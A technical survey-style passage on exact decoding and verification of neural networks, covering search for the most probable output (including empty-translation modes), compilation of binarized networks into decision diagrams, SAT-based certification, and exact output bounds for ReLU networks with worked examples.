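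The search must examine every prefix that is more probable than the mode, however good the incumbent is. There can't be many of these if the mode has a fairly high probability p. Each output has only one prefix of a given length, so the probabilities of all prefixes of that length add up to at most 1, and at most 1/p of them can have probability p or more. For p = 0.0004, that is 2,500 prefixes of each length. But if the mode has 1,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.9, p is about 10⁻⁴⁶ and the limit is too large to be useful. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) point out in *Best-First Beam Search* that the worst-case running time is exponential in the maximum length.

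As with graphical models, best-first search avoids unnecessary prefixes but may need far more memory than depth-first search.

### Why the Viterbi algorithm does not carry over

A hidden Markov model also describes a sequence step by step, but at each step it is in one of a fixed set of hidden states. Each observation depends only on the current state, and each state depends only on the previous one. Given the observations, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states. For each position and state, it keeps only the most probable path that ends there.

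For example, suppose two paths both reach the state "rain" on day three, with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01. Any continuation multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the algorithm can discard the second path. With S states and n positions, this takes about n · S² steps. For 10 states and 100 positions that is 10,000 steps, although there are 10¹⁰⁰ paths. The algorithm is variable elimination on a chain, where what follows depends only on the current state.

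In an autoregressive network, two prefixes that end in the same word can have different continuation probabilities. Suppose the prefixes have probabilities 0.02 and 0.01, and their best continuations have probabilities 0.3 and 0.9. The complete outputs then have probabilities 0.006 and 0.009, so the less probable prefix leads to the more probable output. Because the best continuation depends on the whole prefix, and the search reaches each prefix only once, caching answers would never help. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, give the same reason for not using dynamic programming, which includes the Viterbi algorithm.

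We could restrict the network to the last k tokens, so that prefixes ending in the same k tokens merge. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Viterbi would then take about a billion steps per position for k = 1 and 3 × 10¹³ for k = 2. A network that uses only the previous one or two tokens would also be a poor language model.

Even for a hidden Markov model, the Viterbi algorithm finds only the most probable sequence of states given the observations. Finding the most probable sequence of observations requires summing over the states, so it is a marginal MAP query.

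### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne tested their search on a network that translated 2,169 English sentences into German. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. A search error means the program did not find the mode.

| Search | Search errors | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam size 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
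| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output (the mode) was an empty translation. Ordinary decoding gave usable results only because it failed to find the mode. Beam search with a beam size of 100 took ten times as long as with a beam size of 10 and still missed the mode for 53.6 per cent of the sentences. This can happen because, if more than 100 opening words are more probable than the end token, the search discards the empty output at the first step, even if every full sentence that starts with those words ends up less probable.

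The modes were empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A larger and more carefully tuned network gave an empty mode for 25.8 per cent of the sentences, so the quality of the model matters. Requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source removed the empty outputs, but many of the new modes were still far too short. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the networks were inherently biased towards short outputs.

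A common remedy is to divide the log-probability by the length. An extra token can then raise the score, so the original bound no longer holds and the exact search needs a separate bound for each length. On the shorter sentences where this was feasible, the exact search produced translations of about the right length. Their BLEU score was 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of an ordinary beam search of size 10.

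### Tasks with one right answer

Forster and colleagues ran exact search on a different task, morphological inflection, where a network produces a requested form of a word. For example, the genitive plural of the German word *Bruder* (brother) is *Brüder*. Across 90 languages, the empty output was never the mode of their transformer, the same type of network that Stahlberg and Byrne used. Greedy search missed the mode in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and beam search with a beam size of 10 always found it. The average log-probabilities correspond to probabilities of about 0.54 for the mode and 0.001 for the empty output.

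Neural sequence models therefore don't always have empty modes. Translation models may have them because a sentence has many good translations that must share the probability, while most words have only one correct form. A lack of training data may also cause empty modes. A second type of network in the study had them for 81 per cent of the test words in Zarma, a language with only 56 training examples. Forster and colleagues leave open which explanation holds for translation.

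*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) provides evidence for the first. It compares translation with grammar correction, where fewer different answers are acceptable, using the same network design for both. In grammar correction, beam search with a beam size above 10 always found the mode, and larger beams did no harm. In translation, even a beam size of 500 missed the mode for more than 20 per cent of the sentences in every language pair.

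Exact search was also much faster for grammar correction than for translation. It finished within 1,000 runs of the network for nearly all the sentences to be corrected but only about half of those to be translated, some of which took 100,000 runs or more. This fits the 1/p limit, since the best correction had an average probability of about 40 per cent. The two tasks used different training data, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of ambiguity. But within each task, sentences whose human references differed more tended to need more search, even among sentences of similar length.

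### Is the model at fault, or the query?

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that an empty mode is weak evidence about the quality of a translation network, because even the most probable output may almost never occur. (MAP decoding means searching for the mode.) They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence, choosing each token with the probability the network gave it. For German and English news, the distinct translations in each sample covered less than 10 per cent of the total probability on average. Samples that contained an empty translation contained it only about 1.2 times on average.

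The random translations matched human ones fairly well in length and choice of words, while beam search outputs were usually too short. Eikema and Aziz therefore suggest choosing the translation that is most similar on average to the others in the sample, a rule called minimum Bayes risk decoding. In the ten-token example above, suppose every non-empty output is a single word and the ten words are near-synonyms, with a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the empty output. Every output has a similarity of 1 to itself. The empty output then has an expected similarity of 0.2, while each word has 0.08 + 0.72 × 0.8 ≈ 0.66.

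With 30 samples per sentence, this rule did better than beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala, but worse for German and English news. A single random translation was worse on average than beam search. The experiments support the claim that the mode is unrepresentative, but they do not support replacing beam search in general.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that the most probable output, or mode, of even a perfectly trained model can be bad. Suppose a fraction ε of the training outputs are bad, split equally among 10 bad outputs. If there are 20 equally likely correct outputs, each has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad one has probability ε/10, so a bad output is the mode only if ε exceeds 1/3. If there are instead 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely correct outputs, as there might be for the abstract of a scientific paper, the threshold falls to about 8 × 10⁻³⁰.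 At a rate that low, random sampling would almost never produce a bad output.

Scattered errors have the opposite effect. If each word of a 100-word story has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled, a random story contains about ten misspelled words, but the most probable story has none.

### Exact search in large language models

Yoshida and colleagues also applied exact search to LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and to two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. A new caching strategy reduced the memory needed, so that the search could run on a single graphics processor. The three models received 1,000 instructions, and the smaller models had tasks of their own:

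| Model | Task | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | Completing short stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Following instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Following instructions | 7.7% |

Size alone did not eliminate empty modes. Fine-tuning made them less common, probably because the fine-tuning data always contained a full response. Most of LLaMA's non-empty modes answered factual questions with a single answer, while open-ended requests more often led to empty modes. The fine-tuned models also failed in other ways. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder for missing output in 46 cases, and Guanaco's was often part of the prompt. Even so, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the fine-tuned models' non-empty modes were usually of high quality.

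For translation and stories, Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable output of a fixed length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty output had a probability of about 0.037 per cent. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people," had a probability of 0.007 per cent. Nearly all such outputs were fluent when the length was sufficient, so removing the empty output did not expose another kind of failure.

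These searches were much slower and went no further than 12 tokens. The empty translation of the headline limits the search to about 2,700 prefixes of each length, while the 12-token sentence allows nearly 15,000. Exact search can therefore be fast because a model has a bad mode. Finding the mode could be far harder for a model that almost never stops early and writes long, varied answers.

Newer work on language models often uses approximate search. *Uncertainty-Guided Likelihood Tree Search* (2024), for example, chooses which prefixes to extend by estimating how probable their best continuations are. In translation, *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) tested beam sizes only up to 7 because earlier studies had found very wide beams ineffective. The best size within this range varied widely between target languages.

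### What the most probable output reveals

The probability of the mode shows how widely a model spreads its predictions. If no output has a probability above 0.0004, at least 1,250 different outputs are needed to cover half the total probability. The mode can also expose a flaw that samples would almost never show, such as Alpaca's placeholder.

But the mode may not resemble ordinary outputs, even without noise in the training data. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet almost every sequence tossed will contain dozens of tails. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) lists this among the explanations for bad modes. It also lists the possibility that small errors in a model's probabilities determine which of many improbable outputs ranks first.

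A highly probable answer is not necessarily correct. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that the standard training objective rewards a model for matching its training text and contains no term for whether a statement is true.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) used approximate methods to measure how closely an answer's probability is related to its correctness, testing language models with up to about 8 billion parameters on six sets of questions. Within a set, the answers a model considered more probable were often more likely to be correct, especially in mathematics, so probability could help a user decide which answers to check. But changing the search to find more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy, and among several answers to the same question, the more probable ones were not consistently better.

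## Compiling binary networks into decision diagrams

A search usually answers one query, so each new query about the same network needs another search. Compilation translates the network once, in advance, into a structure on which many queries take time linear in the structure's size. This suits networks whose inputs and neuron outputs are all 0 or 1. Such a network computes a Boolean function, which a decision diagram can always represent, although the diagram may be very large.

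### Ordered binary decision diagrams

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a graph that represents a Boolean function. Each internal node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for 0 and one for 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order, though it may skip some, and ends at a final node, 0 or 1, which gives the function's value. If identical subgraphs would start at two nodes, the diagram keeps only one of them, and it omits any test whose two edges lead to the same node.

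At the corners of the unit square, the two-input network from the first section gives a positive prediction exactly when x1 = 1, so its diagram is a single test of x1. The diagram does not contain x2, which proves that x2 never affects the prediction at the corners. This is harder to see from the network because both hidden neurons take x2 as an input.

### Compiling one neuron

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile networks with step activations, where a neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights can be any real numbers. One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 if

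1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Rounding each number to the nearest integer gives A + B − C ≥ 1, which has the same result for all eight inputs. To compile this neuron, a program reads the inputs in order and keeps only the partial sum:

1. Before the program reads A, the sum is 0, so the diagram has one node for A.
2. After A, the sum is 0 or 1, so there are two nodes for B.
3. After B, the sum is 0, 1 or 2. A sum of 0 can no longer reach the threshold, so the output is 0. A sum of 2 stays at or above it whatever C is, so the output is 1. Only a sum of 1 needs a test of C, and the output is then 1 if C = 0.

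The neuron outputs 1 if at least two of the conditions A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 hold. The two cases where exactly one of A and B is 1 give the same sum, so they share the node for C. The diagram therefore has four nodes, while a full decision tree would have seven.

For n inputs with integer weights, let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The partial sum can take at most about 2W values, so the number of nodes and the running time grow at most in proportion to nW. This is pseudo-polynomial time, which is polynomial in the size of the weights but exponential in their number of digits. For example, with 256 inputs and weights between −1 and 1, keeping two decimal places and multiplying by 100 gives integer weights whose absolute values add up to at most 25,600. Multiplying that sum by n gives about 6.6 million. For arbitrary real weights, the general bound is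 proportional to 2^(n/2), which is about 3 × 10³⁸ for 256 inputs.

Shi and colleagues tested how rounding affects single neurons that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in 256-pixel images. Average accuracy was about 97.8 per cent with one digit of precision and 98.6 with two. With five digits, the compiler ran out of memory in all ten trials. Rounding can change a neuron's output, so a diagram of the rounded neuron gives exact answers about the original only if both neurons agree on every input. A simple solution is to deploy the rounded neuron instead.

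### Reading answers from the diagram

The three-input neuron gives a positive output for A = 1, B = 1, C = 0. A program can find out how many inputs are positive, and how far this one is from a negative output, by working through the diagram from the bottom up:

| Node | Share of inputs with output 1 | Changes needed for output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| C, after a sum of 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B, after a sum of 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
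| B, after a sum of 1 | 3/4 | 2 |
| A | 1/2 | 2 |

We can count the positive inputs by setting each node's value to the average of the values of the two nodes below it. The value at A is 1/2, so four of the eight inputs are positive. If the input variables are independent with known probabilities, a weighted average gives the probability of a positive output.

Finding the nearest change of class is a shortest-path problem. An edge has length 0 if it matches the input's actual value and length 1 otherwise, and each node stores the length of its shortest path to the final node 0. The value at A is 2, so changing any single feature leaves the output positive. Without a diagram, deciding whether an input needs at least k changes to switch class is coNP-complete.

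To check whether a set of fixed feature values is a sufficient reason, the program follows only the given edge for each fixed feature and both edges for every other feature. Fixing A = 1 and B = 1 leads only to output 1, so these values are a sufficient reason. Fixing only A = 1 is not enough, because B = 0 and C = 1 then lead to output 0. To find a minimal sufficient reason, the program starts from the whole input and tries to drop each feature once, which takes n checks. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with the diagram.

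### From neurons to a network

Connecting the compiled neurons in the same way as the original ones gives a Boolean circuit for the whole network. For the two-input network at the corners, the circuit is

(x1 and x2) or (x1 and not x2).

Queries on such a circuit are generally hard, even if every neuron has a small diagram, because different neurons share inputs. The program therefore compiles the circuit as well, starting with a diagram for each input and combining diagrams at each gate until it reaches the output. In this example, combining the diagrams of the two hidden neurons gives the single test of x1.

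Shi and colleagues use sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) for this step. A node of an OBDD splits on the value of one variable, while a node of an SDD can split on a condition about several. It divides the variables into two groups and lists conditions on one group, exactly one of which is true for any input. Each condition comes with a function of the other group that gives the output in that case. For the three-input neuron, one group could be A and B, and the other C:

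- If A and B are both 1, the output is 1.
- If exactly one of them is 1, the output is 1 when C = 0 and 0 when C = 1.
- If neither is 1, the output is 0.

The conditions and functions are themselves SDDs, and a fixed tree determines how the variables split into groups. An OBDD is the special case in which one group always has a single variable. Some functions have SDDs exponentially smaller than any of their OBDDs. An SDD is decomposable and deterministic, like the probabilistic circuits described earlier, but with "and" in place of products and "or" in place of sums. These two properties make it possible to count its positive inputs in a single pass.

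Combining two SDDs with s and t nodes takes time roughly proportional to s · t, and the result can have about that many nodes. The size can therefore grow exponentially with the number of diagrams combined. For ten diagrams with 100 nodes each, the bound is about 10²⁰ nodes.

### Two classifiers for handwritten digits

The main experiment used black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. A 3 × 3 filter reduced each image to a 7 × 7 grid, a 2 × 2 filter reduced this to a 3 × 3 grid, and one neuron took the nine remaining values and chose between two digits. Shi and colleagues trained two such networks to tell ones from twos, using different random starting weights, and compiled each into an SDD:

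| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Total size of the SDD | 3,653 | 440 |
| Pixel changes needed, average over all images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Pixel changes needed, most robust image | 27 | 13 |
| Pixel changes needed, average over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The average over all images covers 2²⁵⁶ inputs, or about 10⁷⁷. To compute it for the positive inputs, the program starts with the set of all of them and repeatedly removes every input that has a neighbour outside the set, where neighbours differ in one feature. An input that remains after k − 1 rounds needs at least k changes. For the three-input neuron, only A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 remains after the first round, and nothing remains after the second. Three positive inputs therefore need one change and one needs two, for an average of 1.25. The program does the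 same for the negative inputs. Each round operates on diagrams instead of individual inputs, though the diagrams can still grow exponentially.

The two networks differ by only 1.25 percentage points in accuracy, but their average robustness over all 2²⁵⁶ images differs by a factor of more than three. However, almost all of these images look like random noise. On the test images, which are real digits, the factor is about 1.7, which is still a useful difference between networks with nearly the same accuracy.

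Another network distinguished zeros from ones with 98.74 per cent accuracy, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes. For one image of a zero, three white pixels were a sufficient reason. Shi and colleagues filled in the other pixels to make the image look like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. The SDD also showed that some pixels never affect the prediction and that others can push it in only one direction.

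These networks were small even by 2020 standards. None of their neurons had more than nine inputs, so an older neuron compiler with the exponential bound was enough, and the pseudo-polynomial method was tested only on single neurons. The networks were trained with sigmoid activations, which were then replaced with step functions, so the exact answers apply only to the step version.

### When the diagram becomes too large

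The variable order can determine whether a diagram is small enough to use. Suppose a network has 20 pairs of inputs and outputs 1 if both inputs in at least one pair are 1. The network needs only 20 hidden neurons and an output neuron. An OBDD that tests the two members of each pair one after the other has 40 nodes. If it tests one member of every pair first, it needs a separate path for each combination of those 20 values, and it has about two million nodes.

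For some networks, every order gives a huge diagram. This follows from *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, in which de Colnet and Marquis map translations between eleven kinds of classifier and logical representation. A program can translate any logical formula written as a list of clauses into a random forest, which is a majority vote of decision trees, and then translate the forest into a binarized network, all in polynomial time. But some of these formulas have no polynomial-size decomposable circuit, and OBDDs and SDDs are special kinds of decomposable circuit. So some binarized networks have no small diagram of either kind, and a faster compiler would not help.

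Restricting the weights to −1 and 1 doesn't avoid this problem. De Colnet and Marquis prove that networks with arbitrary weights and step activations can be translated into binarized networks in polynomial time, although they warn that their translation may be impractical. Narrow layers help, since the earlier method of tracking several partial sums at once produces a diagram of polynomial size for any fixed layer width.

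The map gives worst cases, but small networks can also be slow to compile. Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, measured the average time to compile networks with one hidden layer into OBDDs:

| Inputs, with 10 hidden neurons | Time | Hidden neurons, with 15 inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 s | 5 | 0.80 s |
| 10 | 0.18 s | 10 | 3.39 s |
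| 15 | 3.54 s | 15 | 18.4 s |
| 20 | 102.5 s | 20 | 115.3 s |
| 25 | 2,693 s | 25 | 956.8 s |

A network with 25 binary inputs has only about 33.5 million possible input combinations, and a computer could evaluate such a small network on all of them in seconds. The 45 minutes of compilation are therefore hard to justify for a single count, and make sense only if someone needs the diagram for many later queries.

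### Smaller regions and smaller models

A diagram can be much smaller if it has to be correct only on part of the input space. Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019), in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*, build an OBDD for one region. A learning algorithm proposes a diagram, and a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula has a solution, searches the region for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree. If it finds one, the algorithm corrects the diagram and tries again. If the solver proves that none exists, the diagram is exact on the region.

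For example, the three-input neuron outputs 1 on every input that differs from A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 in at most one value, so a diagram that always outputs 1 is already exact in that region. In general, the finished diagram can be used to count the counterexamples in the region, compute their probability and find what they have in common. But every proposed diagram requires a hard SAT query, and a complicated region can require many proposals.

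*BDD4BNN* (2021) also compiles a network for a given region, but works directly from the network's structure. It divides a binarized network into blocks, each of which adds up its inputs, normalises the sums and applies thresholds. Each neuron in a block is a counting test, as described earlier, and a diagram that tests whether at least k of n inputs are 1 needs at most about n · k nodes. BDD4BNN then combines the blocks' diagrams with the input region. The combined diagram can still grow exponentially, even though the diagram for each test is small.

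Brassart and Simon compile only small submodels, which they train alongside a large network. The final prediction is positive if the large network or any submodel outputs 1, so a sufficient reason for a submodel's positive output is also sufficient for the final prediction. It may not be minimal for the whole system, because another submodel or the large network could guarantee the same prediction with fewer of the same features.

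On four datasets, a single submodel covered 75 to 94 per cent of the positive cases that the whole system recognised. According to the paper, this does not reduce accuracy, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was up to 0.03 lower with three submodels than with an ordinary neural network. False positives are a bigger problem, because the large network can't overrule a submodel. On the Adult income dataset, the submodel wrongly classified 26 per cent of the negative cases as positive.

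The method also explains only positive predictions. If a positive prediction means that a bank approves a loan, it can't explain a rejection. Brassart and Simon are working on a version that explains both positive and negative predictions.

### Searching instead of compiling

Many questions about a binarized network can be answered without a decision diagram. In 2018, *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* gave the first exact translation of a binarized network into a Boolean formula, which a SAT solver could then search for a counterexample. The usual translation turns each neuron into many clauses and extra variables, so even a few hundred neurons can produce a formula with millions of clauses, which slows down the solver.

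*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving the solver a native constraint for each neuron, under which the output is 1 if and only if at least k of n conditions hold. The solver tracks how many conditions are true and how many are undecided. For the three-input neuron, k is 2 and the conditions are A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0. If the search assumes that the output is 1 and A is 0, both remaining conditions must hold, so the solver immediately sets B to 1 and C to 0. Jia and Rinard's earlier solver MiniSatCS used a similar representation but could not produce proofs.

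A counterexample is easy to check, but a claim that none exists needs a proof. Yang and colleagues therefore record the solver's deductions and verify them with a separate checker that has been formally proved correct. This exposed a bug in their solver, which sometimes reversed a neuron's conditions without updating its records and then made wrong deductions.

They tested the system on 960 robustness queries about binarized networks. For 125 of these no counterexample exists, and those were the yes-or-no queries that needed a proof:

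| | New system | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no queries with a checked proof | 124 of 125 (99%) | 77 of 125 (62%) |
| Counting queries with a checked certificate | 827 of 960 (86%) | 41 of 960 (4%) |

Much of the difference comes from checking. One earlier solver settled 123 of the 125 yes-or-no queries, but its checker verified only 67 proofs within the time limit. The earlier counting program finished 663 queries, but its certificates had to list values for a huge number of extra variables, and most were too slow to check. Without proofs, the new solver and MiniSatCS each settled all 960 yes-or-no queries.

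The counts are approximate and use the kind of hashing described in the first section. The program adds random parity constraints, each of which requires an odd or an even number of chosen variables to be 1 and removes about half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough remain, it counts them and doubles the total once for each constraint. If 50 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2²⁰, or about 52 million. With the settings in the test, the estimate has at least an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. The certificate shows that the program calculated correctly, but it can't rule out an unlucky choice of constraints.

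Exact counting was much less successful. Ganak, an exact counter that works on clauses, finished 424 of the 960 queries, and another exact counter finished none. A compiled diagram would give exact counts, but Yang and colleagues did not include a diagram compiler in their comparison.

*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) takes another approach to search, writing the network as linear inequalities over integer variables. The method works forwards from the first layer, and its strength is proving that an input is robust.

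### Networks built from logic gates

Designers can also change the network to suit the solver. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* proposed such changes to the structure and training of binarized networks. Logic gate networks go further by replacing every neuron with a two-input Boolean gate.

There are 16 possible two-input logic gates, including "and", "or" and "exclusive or". The connections between gates are random and stay fixed during training. The training method gives each position a weighted mixture of the 16 gates, adjusts the weights and then keeps one gate per position. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most gates at 1.

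A SAT solver can represent each gate with at most four short clauses, one for each row of its truth table. The random connections don't generally give the network a low treewidth, so the advantage comes more from the simple constraints than from independence.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used a solver to check fairness over all possible inputs. Their formula contains two copies of the network, whose inputs differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender. The solver searches for a pair of inputs that receive different predictions, at least one of them with confidence above a chosen threshold. Confidence is the share of active output gates that belong to the predicted class. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, changing the attribute never changes a prediction whose confidence is above the threshold. A binary search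 finds approximately the lowest threshold for which this holds.

The tests covered five tabular datasets and networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. Within eight hours, the solver found a threshold for gender and ethnicity on all the networks except most of those trained on a German credit dataset with more than 100 gates per layer. Verification was generally faster for datasets with more classes and slower for those with a larger input encoding. For the Adult income data, enlarging the output layer slowed verification considerably but raised accuracy from 82.6 to 83.4 per cent. Enlarging the earlier layers had little effect on verification time.

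Kresse and colleagues also checked robustness to small changes in numerical features, again for all inputs. If the threshold is so high that no prediction reaches it, the guarantee covers no inputs. This happened for the Adult data when each numerical feature could move by four or five steps on its scale.

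## Computing exact output bounds for ReLU networks

A ReLU network with real-valued inputs has no finite truth table, so a program can't compile it into a decision diagram. Exact verifiers instead compute an upper bound on its output and split the problem into cases wherever that bound is too loose.

### Three bounds for one network

The two-input network from the first section is

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2),

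and its largest value on the unit square is 1. Three methods of increasing cost give the upper bounds 2, 1.5 and 1.

Interval arithmetic keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Both weighted sums, z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 − x2, lie between −1 and 1, so both ReLU outputs are at most 1 and f is at most 2. But f cannot reach 2, because z1 reaches 1 only when x2 = 1, and z2 only when x2 = 0. The interval bound is loose because it does not account for both sums depending on the same x2.

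The triangle relaxation keeps the connection to the inputs. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output a satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. Here l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so each output is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two gives

f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = x1 + 1/2 ≤ 1.5.

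This time x2 cancels, as it should. The remaining error comes from the triangles, which allow an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where a ReLU gives 0.

The third method treats each combination of ReLU phases as a separate case. Within a case, f is linear and so are the conditions on the inputs, so a linear program finds the largest value:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Conditions | f | Largest value |
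|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≥ x2 | 2x1 − 1 | 1 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≥ x2 | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is exactly 1. With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, so practical verifiers use relaxations to avoid examining most of them.

### A ReLU as a mixed-integer constraint

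One way to do this is to hand the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces a = z, and setting δ = 0 forces a = 0. If the solver lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on a and z describe exactly the triangle above. The solver therefore starts from the bound of 1.5 and tightens it by fixing one δ at a time.

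The numbers l and u don't have to be the true limits of z, but loose limits make the search longer. With l = −10 and u = 10 for both neurons, the solver still ends at 1, but its first bound is 10.5. Verifiers therefore compute tight limits for every neuron before building the program. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, uses this encoding only for smaller networks.

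### From the output back to the inputs

Solving a linear program for every case is slow on a large network. Linear bound propagation uses matrix multiplications instead, and a graphics processor can run these for many cases at once. For an upper bound, it works as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU of undecided phase with a line. Use a line above the ReLU if its weight in the sum is positive, and a line below it if the weight is negative.
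3. Write the result in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat step 2 until only the inputs remain.
4. Maximise this linear function by setting each input to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

On the running example, this produces x1 + 1/2 and the same bound of 1.5. In a deeper network, the lines in step 2 depend on limits for each hidden neuron, which the program first finds by applying the same procedure to that neuron.

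The best upper line is the top edge of the triangle, but there is a choice of lower lines. Any line a ≥ αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. Suppose x1 is at least 0.6 and we want a lower bound on ReLU(z1)/2 + ReLU(z2). The true minimum is 0.1, at (0.6, 0.6). The bound depends on the slopes α1 and α2:

| α1 | α2 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

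With slopes 1 and 0.5, the terms in x2 cancel and the bound is exact. α,β-CROWN looks for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope it tries gives a correct bound, so it can stop once the bound is good enough.

Several other verifiers work forwards from the inputs with zonotopes, which describe each neuron's value as a linear function of shared variables plus an error term. On the running example, the usual zonotope for a ReLU also gives 1.5. Ladner and colleagues list two entrants that rely on zonotopes, PyRAT and CORA.

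### Splitting on phases

If a bound is too loose, the verifier picks a neuron whose phase is undecided and considers the active and inactive cases separately. This is branch and bound, as in the search for a most probable explanation. For the running example, the incumbent can be f(1, 0) = 1 and the first bound is 1.5. If the second neuron is inactive, f is at most (x1 + x2)/2, which never exceeds 1, so the verifier can discard this case without deciding the first neuron's phase. If the second neuron is active, the bound is still 1.5, and splitting on the first neuron lowers it to 1 in both remaining cases. The search ends with three cases instead of four. Checking only whether f can exceed 1.5 would have needed no split.

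Each split also restricts the inputs, and plain bound propagation ignores this. In an example from an earlier section, x2 is at most 0.6, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, so the output is x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 ≤ x2. Bound propagation can include this condition by adding a multiple of x2 − x1 to the output:

x1 + x2 − 1 + β(x2 − x1), with β ≥ 0.

Since x2 − x1 is never negative in this case, the new expression is never smaller than the output, so any upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the output. With β = 0 the bound is 0.6, with β = 0.5 it is 0.4, and with β = 1 it is 0.2, the true maximum. In the name α,β-CROWN, α stands for the adjustable slopes and β for the adjustable multipliers for split constraints.

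A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that holds for every real input but excludes part of the relaxation. For example, the neuron outputs a1 and a2 satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ x1 on the unit square. Adding this constraint to the triangle relaxation lowers its bound from 1.5 to 1 without splitting. In this example, checking that the cut is valid takes as much work as solving the original problem. Useful cuts come from general rules that take little compute to apply, or from cases that the search has ruled out.

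Whether a split helps can depend on which neuron is split. Suppose x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.6. The true maximum is still 1, and the triangle relaxation gives about 1.27. Splitting on the first neuron lowers the larger of the two new bounds to 1.05, while splitting on the second doubles the number of cases but leaves the larger bound at 1.27. A simple guide is to prefer the neuron whose triangle is taller at z = 0. The height there is −lu/(u − l), which is 0.27 for the first neuron and 0.09 for the second. In a deep network, the verifier must also consider how strongly each neuron affects the output.

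Verifiers can split the input region instead. If we cut the unit square into strips of width h along x2, interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1 + h on the worst strip. Two strips prove that f never exceeds 1.5, and 100 strips give a bound of 1.01, but no finite number of strips gives exactly 1. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs, and cutting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones.

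### What keeps the search short

The difficulty of computing exact bounds depends less on the network's size than on how many neurons have an undecided phase in the input region. A network with a million neurons and 20 undecided phases has at most about a million cases to check, while one with 100 undecided phases can have about 10³⁰. A smaller region usually leaves fewer phases undecided.

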